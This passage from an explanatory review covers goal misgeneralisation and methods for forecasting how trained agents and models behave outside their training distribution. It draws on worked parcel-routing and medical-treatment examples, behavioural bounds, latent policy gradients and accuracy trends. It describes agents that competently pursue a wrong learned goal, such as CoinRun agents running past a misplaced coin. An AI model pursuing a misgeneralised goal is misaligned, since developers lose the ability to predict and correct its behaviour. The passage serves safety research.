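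Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, however the mixture of levels changes. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and this version assumes the agent can observe the whole level.

They then compared actual training methods in three small maze games. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralisation in two of the games unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. Methods based on regret generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. The most advanced of these could edit levels as well as replay them. When given the true maximum score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing.

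In a version of Keys and Chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done. As a result, it provided too little training on those levels, which the agents most needed. The methods cannot amplify distinguishing levels that never appear, unless their edits can create some. They also assume that the reward is correct even in unusual situations, which a developer is least likely to have checked.

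Minimax regret scores a policy only by its results, so it could produce either an adaptive optimiser with the right goal or a set of heuristics that works on every available level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning that training which makes a system more robustly capable without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse, because the system would then competently pursue the wrong goal in more situations.

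Other remedies rely on several models or several attempts. Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from repeated runs of o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while bias did not change. Averaging would therefore help with erratic failures but not with a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues suggest training a range of models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever they disagree. This works only if the models have learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across several random seeds, so CoinRun agents that differed only in their seeds would probably all run past the coin, and the human would not be consulted.

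## Forecasting behaviour outside the training distribution

If every copy of a model makes the same mistake, comparing the copies will not reveal it, so developers need another way to forecast it. The right method depends on whether the model is an adaptive optimiser or follows a learned heuristic. For an optimiser, developers infer its goal and its beliefs about the new conditions, then work out which action would best serve that goal. For a heuristic, they identify the cue that triggers it and assess whether that cue will be present.

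Biologists use two methods to forecast how animals will respond to environmental change caused by people. *Integrating Evolution into Ecological Modelling* describes computer models that predict a population's future from individuals' fitness-maximising decisions. *Rapid environmental change in games* discusses the hypothesis that animals' behaviour after a sudden change depends on cue-response systems that evolved in past environments. The two methods give different forecasts for evolutionary traps. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes one such trap in many species, a preference for less suitable habitats.

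### One agent, two forecasts

Suppose a model decides how to send a shop's parcels. Sending a parcel costs £30 by air and £10 by road, and the shop loses £50 if an urgent parcel is late. During training, 5% of urgent parcels sent by air were late, compared with 60% of those sent by road. The average cost of an urgent parcel was therefore 30 + 0.05 × 50 = £32.50 by air and 10 + 0.60 × 50 = £40 by road. The model sent every order labelled "urgent" by air and everything else by road.

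The model may be minimising cost, or it may have learned to send any parcel labelled urgent by air. A new motorway then raises the on-time rate by road to 90%, so sending an urgent parcel by road now costs £15 on average. An observer who thinks the model minimises cost should predict that it will choose road, while one who thinks it follows the label should predict air, because the parcel is still labelled urgent.

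The first forecast also depends on the model's estimate of road's on-time rate. Road becomes cheaper once that rate passes 55%, so a cost-minimiser that still uses the old figure of 40% will keep choosing air. The table also includes a second change, in which a new order form has no "urgent" label but customers still write that they need the parcel tomorrow.

| Change | Follows the label | Minimises cost, with current beliefs about the road | Minimises cost, with old beliefs about the road |
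|---|---|---|---|
| None | Air | Air | Air |
| The motorway opens | Air | Road | Air |
| The form loses its label | Road | Air | Air |
| Both | Road | Road | Air |

The cue method needs less information, since the observer can ignore costs and delivery times. But the observer has to identify the right cue. The model might be responding to the word "urgent", to the label's colour or to the label's position on the form, and each of these cues would lead to a different forecast for a redesigned form.

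The optimiser method can forecast actions the model has never taken. If a drone service offered 95% punctuality for £12, an urgent parcel would cost £14.50 on average, including the cost of late deliveries, and a well-informed cost-minimiser should start using drones. Knowing only that the model associates a label with air gives no reason to expect this switch.

### What past behaviour can rule out

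In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can forecast from an agent's behaviour without seeing its beliefs directly. They assume that the agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its world model. They represent this model as a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent need not literally contain these equations, as long as they account for its behaviour.

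They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision match what happens in the training environment. The observer knows these results and the utility the agent is maximising. These assumptions give the observer a lot of information, but they don't specify why each decision has the results it does, which matters once conditions change.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. Of these, treatment A helps half and treatment B helps all. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1.

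Treatment B is a less certain forecast than it might seem, because the other 60% of patients had a blood pressure of 0 in training, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when it is 1. Patients with the value 1 may differ in some hidden way that affects how well the treatments work. The AI could believe that, with the drug, a treatment would help all of the other 60% or none of them.

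| | Helped in training, with blood pressure at 1 | Lowest success rate the AI could expect with the drug | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. In one, the success rates with the drug are 80% for treatment B and 20% for treatment A. In the other, they are 40% for B and 80% for A. The AI's expected success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B. In the worst case for B, the AI expects it to succeed 40 percentage points less often than A (40% against 80%). In the worst case for A, the AI expects it to succeed 80 points less often than B (20% against 100%). Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

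Suppose that outcomes are simply good or bad and the AI knows nothing else about each patient. The observer can then rule out a decision d* if there is an alternative d for which

P_d(good, z) > P_d*(good, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the condition that the change imposes, P_d(z) is how often z occurred in training after decision d, and P_d(good, z) is how often z occurred together with a good outcome after d. The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d*. If no alternative d satisfies the inequality, some world model that fits the data makes d* the best choice.

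A forecast is possible if, for example, 90% of patients in training had a blood pressure of 1, and B helped 80% of them while A helped 30%. The AI must then expect B to help at least 72% of all patients, and A to help at most 37% (27% plus the 10% with a different blood pressure), so the observer can rule out A.

More generally, if a fraction q of patients had the new condition under either treatment, behaviour in training can rule something out only if the two treatments' success rates among those patients differ by more than (1 − q)/q. When q is one half or less, this would require a difference greater than 1, which is impossible. In this simple case, behaviour in training therefore rules out nothing unless most training cases already resembled the new one.

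Bellot and colleagues also vary what the observer knows. The observer can rule out a decision only if the lower bound on the AI's preference for the alternative is above zero. A lower bound of −1 means that the observer has learned nothing.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Lower bound, B over A | Lower bound, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the AI's beliefs match the training data | −0.40 | −0.80 |
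| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by a total of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90% of cases where the official one is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| There is no drug, but 90% of a new group of patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI knows that something has changed, but the nature of the change is unspecified | −1 | −1 |

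The third row is the case that matters for goal misgeneralisation. The observer can rule out some behaviour only if they know something about how closely the AI's real goal tracked the intended one in training.

Observers can narrow the bounds by watching an agent grounded in several environments, or by learning more about what causes what. They need wider bounds if the agent only roughly maximises utility. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* questions whether language-model agents behave optimally enough for the usual methods of inferring goals from behaviour to work.

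The bounds also give no protection against a model that follows a learned heuristic. Such a model may keep prescribing treatment A in conditions where any well-informed optimiser would choose B. A developer therefore needs evidence that the model responds to consequences before treating the bounds as a safety guarantee that it won't take a ruled-out action.

### Using tasks to reveal beliefs

An experimenter who can set tasks for an agent learns more than one who only watches it. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover an agent's belief about a single step, such as the chance that a door opens when pushed. The experimenter gives the agent a series of choices between two bets, one on getting exactly r successes in n tries and the other on getting exactly r + 1. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets.

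Suppose a door opens 62% of the time and the agent gets nine tries. An agent that knows this should prefer a bet on exactly six openings to a bet on exactly five or exactly seven. These preferences imply that it puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Lu and colleagues use the midpoint, 0.65, as their estimate.

If the agent's success rate on such tasks is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, with δ below one half, the error in the estimate is at most

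1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where P is the true probability. With nine tries and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.05. If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.09.

The method assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can fully observe its environment. The experimenter also needs to know the true probability to certify the result. Lu and colleagues prove that this approach cannot recover an accurate model of steps that the agent handles badly. They argue that an agent may not need one, because success on a long task often depends on a few crucial steps, such as logging in to a website. A forecaster could also focus on beliefs about the steps a plan would rely on.

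*Active Inference* (2026) takes a related approach called computational phenotyping, which describes an AI agent by the beliefs and preferences that together determine its actions.

### Forecasting goals from the training history

Bellot and colleagues allow for every world model that fits an agent's behaviour, even those that training is very unlikely to produce. A forecaster who knows what training tends to produce might make better predictions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with agents that move through small mazes towards coloured shapes.

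In each stage of training, an agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Some agents trained for one stage, and others for two, with either the same goal or a different one in the second stage. In a later set of runs, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in all, each for 3 million steps per stage.

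They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. Some of the test objects had a new colour, green, or one of two new shapes. There were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, with 100 attempts at each pair. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to forecast the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

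The scores reflected the agents' whole training history:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. Agents trained on another red object before red crosses valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses.

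An observer who assumed that an agent simply pursues its latest goal would therefore often be wrong.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method for forecasting these preferences without running the agent. They call it latent policy gradients, because it simulates training on a few hidden ("latent") numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It works as follows:

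1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. There are ten possible features.
2. Give the agent ten latent numbers, w, and calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability exp(v_a) / [exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1]. The 1 represents reaching neither.
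4. Simulate the first stage of training by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, h(p) is the uncertainty of that outcome, and τ controls how far the agent stays from perfect reliability.
5. Start the second stage from the values of w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the forecasts with the choices of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the errors. All agents share these 57 settings.

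Without a distractor, each stage moves w towards the point where the goal's value equals 1/τ. Earlier stages affect how much later ones change w. For example, suppose 1/τ is 2, all features are equally easy to learn, none affects another, and w starts at zero. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each, for a total of 2. A red ring is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring.

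| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the sequence in the third row, the agent is forecast to reach the cross first 51% of the time and the ring first 31% of the time in a maze with a blue cross and a blue ring, even though rings were its more recent goal. Brown and Young compare their method to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

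They tested the method on kinds of training it had not been fitted to, measuring error by KL divergence. A perfect forecast scores 0.

| Forecasting method | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
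| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error was about 50% lower than that of a uniform guess for two-stage training, and 58% lower for training with distractors. When fitted to all the data and tested on the same data, it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of cases. Knowing about earlier stages improved predictions much more than knowing their order, so the order effects are real but account for little of the variation.

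Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm for all their agents, and trained only one agent for each training history. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals. A language model goes through more varied stages of training, and nobody has a short list of features that describes all its possible goals.

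The method combines the two ways of forecasting. It treats colours and shapes as cues that determine where an agent wants to go, and assumes that the agent can find its way there. The tests show that someone can forecast an agent's destination without knowing whether the agent would adapt to reversed controls. They do not show whether it would adapt, because none of them changed what a move did.

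### Forecasting from trends

A cruder method sets aside goals and cues and predicts a model's performance on unfamiliar data from its overall performance on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of image classifiers and some related systems, tested each on both sorts of data and plotted one accuracy against the other. The points usually fell close to a straight line after they stretched the scales near 0% and 100%.

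The line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite photographs from later years. Models were usually less accurate on the new data, but by a predictable amount. There were already exceptions in 2021. Among models that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

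Later work showed that a good trend can hide serious failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the most accurate models tended to do worst. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

Suppose, for example, that a misleading cue still works for 80 of 100 new images and fails for the other 20. Model X relies on the cue only a little, and gets 64 of the 80 right and 12 of the 20. Model Y, which relies on it heavily and did better on familiar data, gets 76 of the 80 right and 4 of the 20. Model Y is more accurate overall, with 80 correct to Model X's 76, as the trend would predict, but it is much worse where the cue fails.

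Searching thousands of examples for a reversed trend may turn one up by chance or just collect difficult cases. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their groups were coherent in meaning, and MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* adds that they separated out examples that were merely hard to classify. In chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

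The choice of tests may also have made the trend look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes a model's reliance on unreliable cues, and finds that the trend disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test sets it examined still showed the trend, which suggests that they do not expose this reliance. The trend can also depend on training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that it reversed when models fitted mislabelled examples of coloured digits, but remained when training stopped early.

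Success on one unfamiliar test is also a poor predictor of success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. One version of OPT 30B scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where random guessing would give 50%.

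Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that did better than expected on one test also did so on others. They tested each model repeatedly during training, predicted its score from its accuracy on familiar data, and subtracted that prediction from its actual score. If the prediction was 70% and the model scored 75%, the remainder was 5 points. For some pairs of tests, these remainders rose and fell together, while for others they moved in opposite directions. The same pair could show opposite patterns in different models. The study covered only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

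*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's error on familiar text predicted its error on unfamiliar data better than measures of the geometry of its internal representations did. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that good results on some tasks in a domain were weak evidence of good results on other tasks in the same domain.

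A trend also forecasts only how often a model will be right, not what it will do when it is wrong. Nobody could have predicted from the CoinRun agent's high training scores that it would run past a misplaced coin.

### Extending a reaction norm

A forecaster could also fit a curve to a model's behaviour and extend it to conditions nobody has tested. The uncertainty grows quickly with distance, even if the curve has the right shape. For a straight line fitted to n measurements, the standard error of the forecast average at cue level C is

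σ √[1/n + (C − C̄)² / Σ(C_i − C̄)²]

where σ is the typical scatter around the line, C_i are the tested levels and C̄ is their average. With one measurement at each of the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard error is 0.45σ at level 2 and 2.57σ at level 10.

The larger risk is the formula's assumption that the line continues. A line fitted to café model C's orders within its training range would miss the later plateau, and more measurements in that range would shrink the calculated error without revealing the plateau. Hidden reaction norms create the same problem.

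Biologists warn that plasticity may not be useful far outside familiar conditions. *Developmental plasticity* adds that organisms evolve a useful plastic response to an environment only if they encounter it repeatedly. By analogy, a forecaster should expect a sensible response outside a model's training range only if the model has learned a procedure that still applies there.

*Understanding and predicting animal movements and distributions in the Anthropocene* recommends basing forecasts on how animals move and make decisions, not on correlations alone, and fitting them to data from very different environments. For a trained model, the equivalent would be to extrapolate a performance curve only where there is separate evidence about the mechanism behind it. For example, the Sokoban network's path-building procedure was a reason to expect some success on larger boards, which a curve of its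 scores on small boards could not have provided.

### Choosing the next test

A forecaster with several explanations of a model's behaviour should look for conditions in which they disagree. The experimenter first writes down what each hypothesis predicts in each candidate environment, as in the parcel table, and then chooses the environment whose result should be most informative. One measure is

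I = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

where H is the uncertainty of a forecast in bits and both averages weight the hypotheses by their current probability. The first term is high when the experimenter does not know what the model will do. Subtracting the second removes uncertainty that would remain even if the experimenter knew which hypothesis was right.

Suppose the hypotheses "follows the label" and "minimises cost, with current beliefs" are equally likely. Under both, the model sends an ordinary urgent parcel by air with 95% probability, so this test provides 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is correct. After the motorway opens, the probability of air is 95% under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second, so the test provides 0.71 bits. If the model then chooses road, the probability that it minimises cost rises from 50% to 95%. If the two probabilities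 of air were 60% and 40% instead, the test would provide only 0.03 bits, although its result would be just as hard to guess in advance.

The model has only two actions, so no single test in the table can distinguish all three hypotheses once the third, a cost-minimiser with old beliefs, is included. The experimenter can run the motorway and label tests separately. Air in the motorway test and road in the label test indicates the label rule, the reverse indicates a cost-minimiser with current beliefs, and air in both indicates one with old beliefs.

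Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, addresses a similar problem. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, watching an expert in environments where actions have different effects can identify the expert's reward function up to a constant. The learner in that work could not choose the environments, whereas the 2022 paper lets it choose them to gain information about the reward. The paper assumes that the expert behaves roughly optimally, so applying the idea to a model that may be following heuristics requires hypotheses about heuristics as well as reward functions.

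The environment where the hypotheses' forecasts differ most may be a bad test. If it is so strange that the model can no longer act competently, every forecast will fail and the result will provide little evidence for or against any hypothesis. The experimenter should therefore check that the model can perform each of the forecast actions there.

The calculation also covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the parcel model relies on the customer's postcode instead, both tests may give clear but misleading answers. Running some tests in randomly chosen conditions could reveal behaviour that none of the hypotheses predicted.
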